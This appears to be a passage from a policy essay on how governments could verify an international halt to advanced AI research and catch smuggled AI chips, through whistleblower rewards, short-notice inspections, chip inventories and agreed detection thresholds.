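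Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with an international halt to advanced AI research, several of which would also help to detect illicit transfers. One is to pay whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. At those rates, the $252 million settlement with Applied Materials could have earned an informant between $25 million and $76 million, a strong incentive for someone inside a smuggling operation to report it. Scher also suggests short-notice inspections, which the Chemical Weapons Convention allows at any site in any member state. No member has ever demanded one, probably because a mistaken accusation is embarrassing and invites a demand in return.

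Chips are the easiest thing to check, because factories record how many they make. Inspectors could compare that total with the chips that data centres declare, and visit a sample of sites. Location checks would help them catch copied serial numbers. These checks would have exposed a gap as large as Megaspeed's much sooner.

A count of AI chips would miss some. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had roughly 23 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. An inventory accurate to within 1% could still miss 230,000 of them, enough for about 300 clusters of the size that now requires an American licence. Governments would have to agree how large a loss they most need to detect, as nuclear inspectors do when they define a "significant quantity" of uranium or plutonium. They would also have to accept that the smallest laboratories will go undetected.

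They would also have to agree who counts the chips. China already objects to tracking functions in American chips, and the United States would hardly admit Chinese inspectors to Anthropic's data centres. Other countries could start sooner, as Singapore did when it joined the inspection of Megaspeed. BIS could extend the November rule's exemption for American-owned companies to any Brazilian or Malaysian company that let its own government's inspectors count its chips and share the results. The company would get chips as easily as its American competitor, and the inspectors would help BIS's few officers abroad.
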